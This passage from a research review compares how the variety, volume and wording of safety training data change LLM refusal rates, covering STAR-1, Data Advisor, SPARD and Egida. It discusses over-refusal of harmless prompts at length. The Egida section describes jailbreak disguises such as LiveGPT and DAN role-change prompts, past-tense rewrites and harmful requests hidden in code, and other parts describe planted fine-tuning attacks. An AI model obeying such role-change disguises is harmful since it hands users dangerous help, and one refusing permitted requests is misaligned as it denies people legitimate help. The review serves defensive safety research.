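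If spreading helps by filling gaps in coverage, the gain should also be largest at 50 examples, where random draws leave the most gaps. The gain there was only 0.03, but none of the methods achieved much with 50 examples, which may have hidden any benefit. With 1,000 examples, equal coverage is hard to achieve because each of the 14 categories would need about 71, and a category with 2% of this pool has only 50.

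Prototypical sampling offers some indirect support for the idea that similar examples become redundant. It picks the examples nearest the centre of each category, which tend to resemble one another. With 100 examples it did much better than random sampling, scoring 1.52 against 1.84 (lower is better). This advantage was gone by 250 examples, and from 350 onwards prototypical sampling did slightly worse. Typical examples seem useful as the first examples in a category but a poor choice for adding more, although single runs are weak evidence for a difference this small.

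Using only T1 examples helped at least as much as balancing the categories. Averaged over the seven sizes, stratified sampling lowered the harm score by 0.05 compared with random sampling, and restricting it to T1 lowered the score by a further 0.08. The best results came from doing both, which Pham and colleagues describe as synergy. But they tested random sampling from T1 alone only at 50 examples, in their earlier test of the four types, so it's unclear how much balancing the categories adds at larger sizes once every example is a refusal of a harmful request. Their runs on Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral also lack this control, though the T1-only stratified method beat random sampling in all eight comparisons.

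### The 41% claim

The paper's abstract reports a reduction in harmfulness of up to 41% from only 0.05% more training data. One result matches the 41%: T1-only Cossim at 100 examples scored 1.39, which is 41% below 2.37. But adding 100 examples to 20,000 is an increase of 0.5%, ten times the stated figure. An increase of 0.05% would be ten examples, and the smallest set in the experiments had 50. The abstract of the published version, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, repeats the mistake, with both numbers unchanged.

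The 41% reduction from careful selection is also measured against using no safety data. A random set of 100 examples lowers the score by 22%, so choosing the examples well accounts for a little under half of the reduction. That share may be too high, because the same Cossim method scored slightly worse with 150 examples than with 100, which suggests that the result at 100 was partly luck. T1-only stratified sampling, averaged over several draws, gave a reduction of 33%.

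### STAR-1: from 530,000 requests to 1,000

*STAR-1* made diversity a goal from the start in building safety training data for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. It began with 529,816 requests from 18 existing sources and removed duplicates and near-duplicates in three passes. The first looked for shared runs of five to eight words, the second compared the words of whole requests, and the third compared their embeddings. The same passes removed requests that were too close to the test questions, leaving 40,961 requests.

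Removing 92% of a collection is weaker evidence that safety data are redundant than it sounds, because much of the repetition came from how the sources were made. BeaverTails contributed about 185,000 entries but has fewer than 17,000 distinct prompts, and several other sources had borrowed prompts from BeaverTails or from Anthropic's red-teaming data.

GPT-4o then sorted the requests into eight categories:

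- harassment, hate and discrimination
- sexual and adult content
- violence and physical harm
- self-harm
- illicit and criminal behaviour
- misinformation and disinformation
- privacy and personal data
- intellectual property violations

The researchers wrote a policy for each category and gave DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, the policy along with the request. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a chain of thought that applied the policy, followed by an answer. GPT-4o scored each result from 0 to 10 on safety, on whether it used only the relevant rules, and on the soundness of the reasoning. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three.

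The last step cut these to 1,000 while evening out the mix. For an example x, let p_s be the share of the remaining data that comes from the same source, and p_c the share in the same harm category. The rule gives x a discard score of

p_s × p_c if both shares are at least average, and 0 otherwise

and repeatedly removes the example with the highest score. An example whose source has 40% of the data and whose category has 30% scores 0.12, so it goes before one with shares of 20% and 15%, which scores 0.03. An example in a below-average category scores 0 however common its source is, so the rule protects thin categories.

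*STAR-1* acknowledges that its final set is still uneven because some categories had few examples with perfect scores. A strict quality filter can therefore make a dataset less balanced. If the model writing the answers does badly on one kind of harm, few examples of that harm will pass the filter.

Training on the 1,000 examples raised the share of safe responses across four benchmarks by an average of 40 percentage points. The five models tested had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The smallest model's share rose from 35.8% to 90.3%, and the largest model's from 68.4% to 96.1%.

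The ablations, which change one ingredient at a time, provide less evidence about the cause. Two of the models were also trained on SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset for reasoning models, and on 1,000 lower-scoring examples from the same 41,000 candidates. The table shows the share of safe responses.

| Safety training data | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 random examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
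| SafeChain, all 40,000 examples | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| Candidates with an average score of 7.7, 1,000 examples | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| *STAR-1*, 1,000 examples | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Using 40 times as much SafeChain data added 5.2 points for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger. Replacing the lower-scoring candidates with perfect ones added 14.3 and 9.4 points without increasing the volume. This is good evidence for quality over volume, at least once a model has 1,000 examples. None of these runs varied the number of categories or their balance while holding quality fixed, so they don't show whether diversity helps. A direct test would compare the final set with 1,000 examples drawn at random from the 2,368, and with 1,000 from only two or three categories. The size comparison also used SafeChain data, so it doesn't show whether 300 examples from *STAR-1* would have done as well as 1,000.

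The form of the answers also mattered. When the researchers deleted the chains of thought and kept only the final answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 90.3% to 54.1%, while the 8-billion-parameter model's fell by only about five points. Ordinary chat models, which do not write out their reasoning, became slightly safer without the chains of thought than with them.

Even with training examples for every harm, the models still refused too many harmless requests. The researchers wrote 915 harmless requests with the same structure as the harmful ones and added them to the training data with helpful answers. On XSTest, the average rate at which two models avoided over-refusal rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while their safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. A developer who spreads examples over many harms may therefore also need harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones.

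### Data Advisor: writing examples for the gaps

Sampling can only rebalance examples that already exist. *Data Advisor* (2024), from researchers at the University of Southern California and Amazon, instead used a language model to look for gaps in the data and write new examples for them. The method repeats three steps:

1. The model updates a short summary of the harms in the dataset, adding a line of at most five words if the latest example concerns a new one.
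2. It reads the summary and names a kind of harm that is missing, such as cyberbullying.
3. It writes new harmful requests about that harm, using a few existing requests as a guide.

A separate model, Llama 2 7B Chat, wrote the safe replies. The researchers compared the results with those of Self-Instruct, an earlier method that asks a model for more requests like the existing ones, without summarizing them or looking for gaps. Both methods used Mistral 7B Instruct to generate requests, and each produced 10,000. The researchers added 9,000 ordinary instructions to each set and used it to train 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Llama 2 and Falcon that had no earlier safety training.

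On CatQA, a test of 550 harmful questions in 11 equal categories, *Data Advisor* raised the share of safe responses by an average of 51.6 points, compared with 41.5 for Self-Instruct. On BeaverTails the gains were 31.3 and 26.7 points. Scores on a general knowledge test were also slightly higher.

Unlike most of this literature, the paper gives results by category. On CatQA, the harmful response rate was about as low as with Self-Instruct, or lower, in every category. It fell to zero for adult content, child abuse, hate and violence, and tailored financial advice. The largest differences from Self-Instruct were:

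| Test | Category | Further reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| CatQA | Economic harm | 24 points |
| CatQA | Adult content | 20 points |
| CatQA | Child abuse | 20 points |
| CatQA | Illegal activity | 20 points |
| BeaverTails | Terrorism and organized crime | 28 points |
| BeaverTails | Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | 22 points |

Each CatQA category has 50 questions, so 24 points is 12 questions. These improvements would fit the argument for spreading examples if Self-Instruct had neglected economic crime and terrorism. Checking this would require the number of training examples each method produced for each harm, but the paper breaks down only the test results by category.

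This is a better test of breadth than the one by Pham and colleagues because both methods generated 10,000 requests, but the two sets also differed in how much they repeated themselves. The proportion of distinct eight-word sequences was 91.8% for *Data Advisor* but never above 42% for Self-Instruct, which evidently generated many requests in nearly the same words. The 10-point gain on CatQA could therefore come from covering more harms or from repeating less. A set of 10,000 distinct requests, all about fraud, would separate the two explanations.

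The method also spreads examples thinly across harms. It generated ten requests per round, so 10,000 requests took about 1,000 rounds. A check of its intermediate steps found that 75% of the gaps it identified were new, which implies roughly 750 differently named harms with a dozen or so requests each. The method still worked, which somewhat eases the worry about slow starts. This suggests that a model does not need dozens of examples under each narrow label, perhaps because so many of the labels overlap.

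However, the loop has no stopping rule. Its second step always prompts for a category missing from the list, even when the useful ones have run out. In round 226 it generated spreading disease among a specific group of people, which is plainly harmful. By round 453 it had generated "Conceptual Discombobulation", with a request for ways to challenge the foundations of a philosophical belief and cause confusion. Philosophy teachers routinely do something close to this, and a model that learns to refuse such requests becomes less useful. The experiment measured usefulness mainly with a multiple-choice knowledge test, which would not reveal this kind of over-refusal.

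### When the model is about to learn something else

Other considerations besides diversity matter when safety examples have to protect a model during further tuning. In *SPARD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models that were already safe on school mathematics problems or science questions. They added harmful requests with harmful answers, equal to 10% of the original task data, to imitate an attack by a customer of a fine-tuning service.

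Chen and colleagues first tested whether it helps to choose safety examples that resemble the tuning data. They measured each candidate's relevance by its cosine similarity to the closest example in the tuning set. The attack success rate after tuning was 68.8% with low-relevance safety examples and 11.4% with examples of moderate to high relevance. It rose again to 16.6% when the average similarity reached about 0.94. They attribute this rise to redundancy, since the most similar examples covered only a narrow range of harms and left too few examples for the others.

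Their selection rule therefore rewards both relevance and variety. It uses a determinantal point process, a way of choosing sets that favours items unlike one another. The probability of choosing a set C is proportional to

(Π qᵢ^(2β)) × det(L_C)

The first factor multiplies the relevance scores of the examples in the set, and β controls how much relevance counts. L_C is a matrix of the similarities between the chosen examples, and its determinant shrinks as they become more alike. For two examples with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0.96 when s is 0.2 and 0.19 when s is 0.9.

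Suppose two candidate examples each have a relevance of 0.95 and a similarity to each other of 0.95. With β at 4, the researchers' setting, the rule gives this pair a weight of 0.04. Replacing one example with another that has a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity of only 0.5 to the remaining one raises the weight to 0.14, which makes the new pair about three times as likely to be selected.

In practice, the algorithm adds one example at a time, choosing the one that most increases the determinant of the relevance-weighted table. It needs no list of harm categories, so the result does not depend on whether someone counts fraud as one category or ten.

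Chen and colleagues combined this rule with a different training method. After each step on the task data, the algorithm checks the loss on a safety example and, if the loss is above a threshold, updates the weights to lower it. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct after tuning on the mathematics problems, averaged over four sources of planted harmful data. Safety examples make up 3% of the tuning data in every row that includes them.

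| Safety examples | How training uses them | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.9% |
| Random | Mixed into the tuning data | 73.6% |
| Random | Checked after each step | 15.9% |
| Most relevant | Checked after each step | 16.5% |
| Relevant and varied | Checked after each step | 9.5% |

Choosing the most relevant examples was no better than choosing at random. Relevance helped only when combined with variety, which supports spreading examples across categories. But the choice of examples mattered much less than the training method. Checking random examples after every step, instead of mixing them in, lowered the rate by nearly 58 points, and selecting better examples lowered it by another six points.

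"Relevance" here probably means relevance to the harmful requests planted in the tuning set, rather than to mathematics. A refusal to help make a weapon resembles a planted question about weapons far more than it does a sum about apples, and Chen and colleagues observed that the most relevant examples clustered around the attack data. Their method may therefore work largely by finding refusals that counter the particular harms in the attack. The test prompts came from held-out parts of the same four datasets that supplied both the attacks and the safety examples, which would favour such a method. A developer whose tuning data contain no harmful requests might gain much less from choosing safety examples by relevance.

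## The view that volume matters more than variety

People who hold the volume view think refusal carries over from one harm to another, so an example on a familiar subject helps nearly as much as one on a new subject. They therefore think a developer should collect as many examples as possible. If a developer could buy another thousand requests about hacking cheaply but would have to pay specialists to write a hundred about self-harm, they would recommend buying the hacking requests. People who think a few hundred examples are enough also expect categories to matter little, but supporters of the volume view think a model trained on so few is still much easier to trick than it needs to be.

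The main experimental support for this view comes from Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, who conclude that safety datasets need thousands of examples, and that a variety of topics and attack styles helps but "is not fundamental". They wanted to know how little data would be enough for a developer with a small budget, whereas the makers of recent models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had often used millions of preference pairs.

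### The Egida dataset

Their dataset, Egida, starts from 2,949 harmful requests in nine public collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers labeled each request by hand with one or more of 27 topics and removed near-duplicates. They then disguised every request with 20 different jailbreaks. In one example, the user tells the model that it is now LiveGPT, a system with no guidelines, and then asks how to harm their sister.

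Eighteen of the disguises came from earlier research. For the other two, a language model rewrote the request in the past tense or as a technical report. With the plain wording, each request has 21 versions, which would make 61,929 in all. The dataset has 61,830, probably because the researchers dropped cases where the language model refused to rewrite the request.

They merged the 27 topics into nine groups and kept the training and test material apart:

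| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Violent crimes; cybercrime; sexual crimes and erotic content; hate and harassment; fake news and misinformation; dangerous acts and self-harm | Illegal weapons and substances; non-violent crimes; health |
| Attack styles | 11, including the past tense, technical reports and requests hidden in Python code | 9, including the LiveGPT kind and "DAN", which tells the model it can do anything |

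The test styles included the two that had drawn the most unsafe answers from the original models. A model therefore can't do well on this test by memorizing subjects or styles. Some of the held-out subjects are closely related to the training subjects, though. For example, the training data includes bioterrorism as a violent crime, and the test includes bioweapons as an illegal weapon.

Each of the four models had its own training set of 2,153 to 6,410 pairs, built from its unsafe answers. The safe reply in each pair was written for the plain question, so the same reply was used for every disguised version of it. DPO on these pairs teaches the model to respond to the LiveGPT version as it would to the plain question about the sister.

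### What more examples did

As the researchers added data, attack success fell in all four models, by 10 to 30 percentage points overall. The model card *Qwen2.5 72B Instruct Egida DPO* gives exact figures for the largest model.

| Test | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Egida, held-out topics and styles | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| ALERT, with Egida's test disguises | 32.9% | 21.0% |
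| ALERT, with its own attacks | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| DELPHI, controversial questions | 5.1% | 4.2% |

According to the Egida paper's abstract, the most successful attack style ended with a success rate of about 5%. That can't be true of this model, on which the styles averaged 12.5%.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report that most of the improvement came in the first 2,000 examples, except for Qwen 2.5 7B, which improved steadily to the end of its much larger training set. The training set for Qwen 2.5 72B had barely more than 2,000 pairs, so the evidence that returns flatten after 2,000 comes from the two Llama models.

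Llama also needed far less data than Qwen. After 1,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than Qwen 2.5 72B, a model nine times its size. The researchers could not explain the difference. Both developers had pretrained their models on similar amounts of text and had already used DPO. The number of examples that is enough for one model may be far too few for another.

The longest of these training runs would have cost about $3 in rented computing time for a small model and $20 for a large one, so a developer's main expense is obtaining the requests and checking the answers.

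### More topics at the same volume

To compare volume with variety, the researchers trained the models on one, two, four or six of the topic groups. They also varied the number of attack styles from one to twelve (presumably the eleven training disguises and the plain wording). Their graphs plot attack success against training set size, with a separate line for each number of topics, so readers can compare one topic with six at the same number of examples, the relevant comparison when the budget is fixed.

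Extra variety lowered attack success in some places, but the researchers judged the reduction insignificant. Volume had the stronger effect. They present these results as curves, without a table of values or a statistical test, so readers can't tell how many percentage points variety took off the attack success rate. The vertical axes run to 50% or 60%, and a benefit of three or four points would be easy to miss. Pham and colleagues' balanced sampling lowered attack success by four points at 150 examples, so an effect of that size could be present in the Egida graphs too.

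The result for attack styles is harder to reconcile with the spreading view. Attack success differed much more between styles than between topics, which suggests that the models most needed to learn about styles. Yet with the same number of examples, training on twelve styles was not clearly better than training on one. The most successful attack styles also differed between models, even within a family, so a developer can't easily reuse a list of weaknesses found in another model.

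A developer can't always choose volume over variety, either. One topic contains fewer requests than six topics do, so the largest training sets in the experiment drew on the most topics. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues themselves note that the number of fundamentally distinct harmful requests is limited. A developer who keeps adding requests about hacking will eventually repeat earlier ones in new words.

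### Why this result differs from the case for spreading

Pham and colleagues concluded that category diversity was crucial, from an experiment that differs from this one in nearly every respect.

| | Category balancing, Pham and colleagues | The Egida experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Mainly Llama 2 7B, without safety training | Four chat models with safety training |
| Training method | SFT, mixed with 20,000 ordinary instructions | DPO on safety pairs alone |
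| Training requests | Mostly direct | Mostly disguised |
| Safety examples | 50 to 1,000 | Up to 6,410 |
| Comparison | Random or equal shares of many categories | One, two, four or six topic groups |
| Harms in the main test | Largely the same as in training | Absent from training |

The last row probably matters most. Adding examples about self-harm should mainly make a model safer on self-harm, but the Egida test has no self-harm category, so it would largely miss this benefit. The test measures whether examples about self-harm and hate speech help with requests about drugs and fraud more than examples about hacking alone would. That is useful to know because users will always find subjects that the developer left out. But a developer also cares about the subjects they included, and the experiment provides little information about those.

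The ALERT results weaken this objection somewhat. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues describe adding their test disguises to ALERT's requests but do not describe removing the training topics from it. ALERT is a broad benchmark, so it probably includes some of them. If so, a direct benefit from variety could have appeared in these results, but the researchers saw no clear one.

Disguises could also explain the difference. A chat model that refuses a plain request for a drug recipe but answers the LiveGPT version can already recognize the subject as harmful. It has to learn to ignore the story around the request, which is much the same task whether the request is about drugs or hacking. Pham and colleagues' base model started without refusals, so it had to learn which subjects to refuse.

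The models' earlier training also makes "one topic" a misleading description. Meta and Alibaba had already trained these chat models for safety, presumably on every common kind of harm, so a run on cybercrime alone adds cybercrime examples to that earlier data. The finding may well hold for a developer who wants to harden a finished chat model, but it is weak evidence about how Meta should have divided the original data.

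DPO on a model's own failures may also reduce the benefit of variety. Sampling across categories is one way to avoid filling the training set with requests that the model would soon have refused anyway, and selecting failures partly achieves this without considering categories.

No experiment varies these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which one explains the disagreement. The results also conflict less than the conclusions do. Pham and colleagues' gain from balancing was clearest at 150 examples and had disappeared at 500, while the Egida comparison mostly concerns sets of a thousand or more. Both results are consistent with variety mattering when examples are scarce and mattering less when they are plentiful.

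### The same requests in new disguises

The number of Egida examples overstates how many different harms the model is trained on. Each training request can appear up to twelve times, once in plain words and once in each of the eleven disguises. A training set of 2,153 pairs could therefore contain as few as 180 distinct requests, and one of 6,410 as few as 535. The true numbers are probably higher, because every model resisted some of the disguised requests, but they must be below 2,949.

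The gap between "a few hundred" and "thousands" is therefore smaller than it looks when only distinct requests are counted. It is also unclear whether a developer should count these disguises as volume or variety, because a new disguise teaches the model nothing about a new harm but does give it a different problem to solve.

More examples also mean more training. The smaller models learned from batches of eight pairs, so going from 2,000 examples to 4,000 raises the number of adjustments in one pass from 250 to 500. Each adjustment was tiny, with a learning rate (which sets the step size) of 10⁻⁷. Some of the benefit of volume may therefore have come from the extra steps, in which case several more passes over a smaller set would have done nearly as well. A developer would want to try that before paying for another 2,000 examples.

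### A larger set that worked worse

In Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, training on about five times as many pairs produced much more harmful models. The paper mainly studies the order in which a model sees its examples, but its ordinary DPO runs can be used to compare two datasets.

The researchers started with "abliterated" versions of the chat models Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B, meaning that the models' built-in refusals had been removed. Before any new training, these versions gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of test requests, depending on the model and the test. Unlike in the Egida experiment, the models therefore had to learn to refuse mostly from the new examples.

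The researchers built the smaller dataset from two public collections of preference pairs, PKU-SafeRLHF and part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify every answer as safe or harmful, and kept only the pairs in which the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one harmful. This left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs.

| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before cleaning | 43,452 | 49,388 |
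| Preferred answer harmful | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected answer safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept | 6,962 | 3,969 |

Kumar and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as effectively inverted. Their figures imply that fewer than 1% of its pairs, and about 2% of those in HH-RLHF, were inverted, meaning that the preferred answer was harmful and the rejected one safe. In most of the discarded PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, both answers were harmful and annotators had preferred the less harmful one. Most of the discarded HH-RLHF pairs had two safe answers, and annotators had preferred the more helpful one. DPO on such pairs teaches the model something, but mostly something other than refusal. A developer who counted all 92,840 pairs as safety examples would have had about an eighth of the volume that the total suggests.

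The researchers set some of the cleaned pairs aside for testing and trained each model on about 7,400, with five passes over the data. They then measured harmful responses on AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. GPT-4o-mini again judged the answers, and it agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample of 200.

The larger dataset comes from BeaverTails, which has several answers to each prompt. Pairing every safe answer to a prompt with every harmful one, up to 50 pairs per prompt, gave 45,175 pairs from only 4,617 prompts. Training used about 36,300 of these pairs. The table shows the harmful response rate after training with ordinary DPO, averaged over the three tests.

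| Safety training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 89% |
| About 7,400 cleaned pairs | 22% | 38% |
| About 36,300 BeaverTails pairs | 72% | 59% |

The larger set barely reduced Llama's harmful answers, while the smaller one cut them by about three quarters. The BeaverTails figures come from single runs, and the others are averages over three. Chance probably doesn't explain Llama's 50-point gap, since its three runs on the cleaned data differed by only a few points. Qwen's 20-point gap is less certain because its results varied much more from run to run.

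Much else changed along with the number of pairs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of volume. The BeaverTails pairs seem to have been noisier. After training on the cleaned data, the Llama model ranked the safe answer above the harmful one in 89% of pairs it had not seen, compared with 63% after training on BeaverTails. Guessing would give 50%. Kumar and colleagues relied on the original annotators' labels for BeaverTails and do not report rechecking each answer with GPT-4o-mini. The mix of harms was probably different too.

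The larger set also repeated each prompt word for word in about ten pairs, with different combinations of the same answers. Egida repeated requests too, but disguised them in new ways. In addition, many safe answers in BeaverTails are not refusals, and Pham and colleagues had already found that training on them worked less well than training on refusals of requests from the same dataset.

The comparison shows that a developer can multiply the number of pairs with little effort and end up with a worse model. Pairing each of five safe answers with each of five harmful ones turns ten answers into 25 "examples" without adding a new request. The comparison does not refute the claim that more examples help when their quality stays the same.

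Kumar and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO on the original chat models, with their refusals intact. After training on the cleaned pairs, these models gave harmful answers only about 2% of the time, but they had already refused almost everything before the training.

### Different amounts of the same data

A better test of volume is to train on different fractions of one dataset. Kumar and colleagues did this with their own method, which trains on pairs of safe and harmful answers in three stages, from easy to hard. A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's answer to the request already resembles the safe answer more than the harmful one. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference model for the next.

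The researchers drew half or three quarters of the pairs from each stage, which kept the mix of difficulty the same. The full cleaned set in this experiment had roughly 8,700 pairs. The table again shows the average harmful response rate across the three tests.

| Model and data | Half | Three quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, cleaned pairs | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B, cleaned pairs | 46% | 16% | 4% |
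| Qwen 3 8B, BeaverTails pairs | 24% | 21% | 23% |

More of the cleaned pairs helped Qwen a great deal, but the second half of the same data made no visible difference for Llama. Qwen also gained nothing from doubling the BeaverTails data from about 18,000 pairs to 36,000. Much as in the Egida experiment, more data helped one model up to some point and did nothing for another that had already reached it. Doubling the data also doubled the number of training steps, so it is again unclear which of the two caused the improvement.

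These results come from single runs, and some of the exact figures are unreliable. In three separate runs with slightly fewer cleaned pairs, Qwen averaged 13% with this method, not 4%. The difference between using three quarters of the data and all of it could be partly due to chance, but the fall from 46% is probably too large for chance to explain.

How the researchers used the data mattered at least as much as its volume. Qwen's harmful response rate was 59% after ordinary DPO on all the BeaverTails pairs, but 24% after the easy-to-hard method on half of them. On the cleaned data, the easy-to-hard method did better with three quarters of the pairs than ordinary DPO did with all of them, for both models. Someone who had only run ordinary DPO might have concluded that Qwen needed many more examples.

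### What large volumes cost

Extra safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues saw this with 2,000 SFT examples. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested for it with OR-Bench, a collection of about 80,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic, including a harder subset of about 1,000.

Three of the four models changed little on these tests during the main experiment. The refusal rate of Llama 3.1 70B, the safest of the four, climbed once it had trained on more than 2,000 examples and passed 20% on both versions near 4,000. Its written answers to general knowledge questions also moved much further from the expected wording, but its multiple-choice scores held up, so the training seems to have changed how it replied more than its ability to find the right answer.

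To test larger volumes, the researchers added requests from three other sources, disguised in the same ways as Egida's training data, and trained two models on sets of 10,000 to 100,000 examples. With 50,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the full OR-Bench and 70% of the hard subset. Qwen 2.5 72B stayed stable even at 100,000, though by then it had lost around 10% of its score on a set of general ability tests.

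"Stable" needs a small qualification. According to *Qwen2.5 72B Instruct Egida DPO*, the smaller original training set had already raised this model's refusals on the hard subset from 10.2% to 17.0%. The rate on the full version hardly moved, from 1.5% to 1.6%, so a developer who checked only the easier prompts would have missed the change.

The refusal rates are probably too high in absolute terms, because the researchers counted any reply containing one of a long list of phrases as a refusal. The list includes "I don't" and "harm reduction", so a helpful answer about drug safety could be counted as a refusal, a problem the researchers acknowledge. Even so, a jump to 70% is hard to explain by phrasing alone.

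The added requests were also a random, unlabelled sample, whereas the researchers had read all of Egida's. If some were harmless and had refusals as the preferred answer, they would have directly taught the models to over-refuse, and data quality would be part of the cause. The paper reports refusals and general ability for these large runs but not attack success, so it is unclear whether the extra tens of thousands of examples made the models any safer.

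Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against adding ordinary training data as a remedy. When they replaced a quarter, half or three quarters of the safety pairs with general preference data, every mixture left the models easier to trick. They measured only attack success in this comparison, not over-refusal. *STAR-1* found that training on harmless requests built to resemble harmful ones reduced over-refusal with a modest loss of safety, which many developers would accept.

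Volume alone does not determine over-refusal. Kumar and colleagues trained models on about 7,400 pairs for five passes, and the models refused at most 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Those models had started with their refusals removed and still answered many harmful requests after ordinary DPO, so they tended to comply. Llama 3.1 70B started with its refusals in place, and its over-refusal rate on OR-Bench passed 20% with about half as many examples. The tests differ, so the rates are not directly comparable, but a developer adding data to an already cautious model has more reason to check for over-refusal at every step.

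## The view that the content of each example matters more than its category

Suppose two developers each write answers to the same 1,000 harmful requests. One answers every request with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The other explains each time what is wrong with the request. The two datasets have the same number of examples in each category, but people who hold this view expect models trained on them to behave quite differently. They think a developer learns little from counting the examples in a category such as fraud and should read them instead.

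Pham and colleagues got safer models by training only on refusals of harmful requests, and Kumar and colleagues got more harmful models from the larger of two datasets. But in both cases, the requests differed as well as the answers. The experiments below test this view better because most of them change only the wording.

### The same requests with different answers

Most answers in Bianchi and colleagues' dataset combine a stock refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that", with a rationale that explains the refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* separates the two. The researchers took 256 harmful requests from the dataset and had a larger Llama model rewrite the answers in three versions, with only the statement, only the rationale, or both. They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary Alpaca instructions and trained four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. All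 three versions use the same requests, so the mix of harms is identical.

When a user asked how to blow up a house, the Llama model trained on both parts apologized and declined. The one trained on rationales alone replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous, and gave no instructions. When the user asked how to blow up a balloon, the first model apologized again, while the second explained how to do it.

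The researchers then repeated the training with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. A good model answers the harmless prompts in XSTest and refuses the plainly harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct.

| Safety examples | Answers contain | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Statement only | 48% | 2% |
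| 256 | Rationale only | 71% | 6% |
| 256 | Both | 39% | 2% |
| 512 | Statement only | 32% | 0% |
| 512 | Rationale only | 75% | 4% |
| 512 | Both | 37% | 1% |
| 1,024 | Statement only | 24% | 0% |
| 1,024 | Rationale only | 71% | 1% |
| 1,024 | Both | 36% | 2% |
| 2,048 | Statement only | 16% | 0% |
| 2,048 | Rationale only | 70% | 0% |
| 2,048 | Both | 35% | 1% |

Using eight times as many examples cut the share of harmless prompts that the model answered from 48% to 16% when the examples contained only statements, but the share stayed at about 70% when they contained only rationales. So the over-refusal that Bianchi and colleagues saw with 2,000 examples may have come more from the apology at the start of most examples than from the number of examples. The other three models lost some helpfulness as rationales were added, with Qwen 2.5 7B, for instance, falling from 65% to 54%. But rationales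 alone beat the other two versions on XSTest for every model and at every size.

These rates look low partly because the judge counted any reply with a disclaimer or a moral warning as a refusal, even if the reply went on to help. Human raters agreed closely with the judge, and put the rationale-only Llama model at 74%, compared with the judge's 71%.

Models trained on rationales alone were slightly less safe in some runs. With 512 examples, Mistral 7B answered 12% of the MaliciousInstruct requests and Gemma 2 9B answered 11%, compared with 2% and 0% after training on statements. The pattern did not hold on four harder test sets, which include jailbreaks. On those sets, the Llama models trained on 256 examples gave harmful answers 20% of the time on average with rationales alone, 21% with both and 25% with statements alone.

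Llama's harmful compliance on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct was between 2% and 6% with 256 examples, so more examples could hardly lower it. The harder tests left plenty of room for improvement, but the researchers ran them only on the models trained with 256 examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show that examples beyond the first 256 only increase over-refusal. The extra examples also raised the safety share of the training data from 20% to 67%, if the ordinary data stayed at 1,024 examples, as the description implies.

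### Why the opening words matter

If nearly every safety answer opens with "I'm sorry", the model can learn to predict that opening from a rough sign of danger, such as the word "kill", without working out what the user wants. A rationale for the answer has to open with something that fits the request, so the model has to use more of the request's meaning to predict it.

The researchers measured this with the entropy of the first-token probabilities. On AdvBench's harmful requests, the entropy was 0.04 for the Llama model trained on both parts and 1.11 for the one trained on rationales alone. If these values use natural logarithms, they are equivalent to choosing among 1.04 and 3.0 equally likely tokens, respectively. On harmless XSTest prompts, the values were 0.25 and 0.84, so the first token from the model trained on both parts was also quite predictable on questions it should have answered.

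Several more versions of the 256 examples help show which feature of the answers causes the damage. The figures are again for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Safety answers in the training data | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% |
| One of 15 different refusal statements, then rationale | 55% |
| Rationale, then refusal statement | 60% |
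| Rationale that avoids naming the requested act | 66% |
| Rationale only | 71% |
| First sentence of the rationale only | 74% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80% |

Moving the refusal from the start of the answer to the end raised the rate by 21 points, although the request stayed the same and the wording hardly changed. "Thank you for asking!" has nothing to do with safety, but it did nearly as much harm as an apology, presumably because it appeared only in the safety examples and so distinguished them from the rest. Length does not explain the results either, since the one-sentence rationales average 98 characters and the refusal statements 89.

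Varying the refusal statement is a less reliable remedy than the table suggests. Gemma 2 9B answered 44% of the harmless prompts with or without the variation, and Mistral's compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests rose from 1% to 10%.

In another experiment, the researchers gave refusal statements only to the 51 or so training requests that contained a particular word, and rationales alone to the rest. They then asked 50 harmless questions containing each word. When the statements went with "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%, while its rate for "kill" questions barely changed. A developer who labelled those training requests "violence" would miss that the model had partly learned to refuse harmless questions containing "shoot", such as questions about photography.

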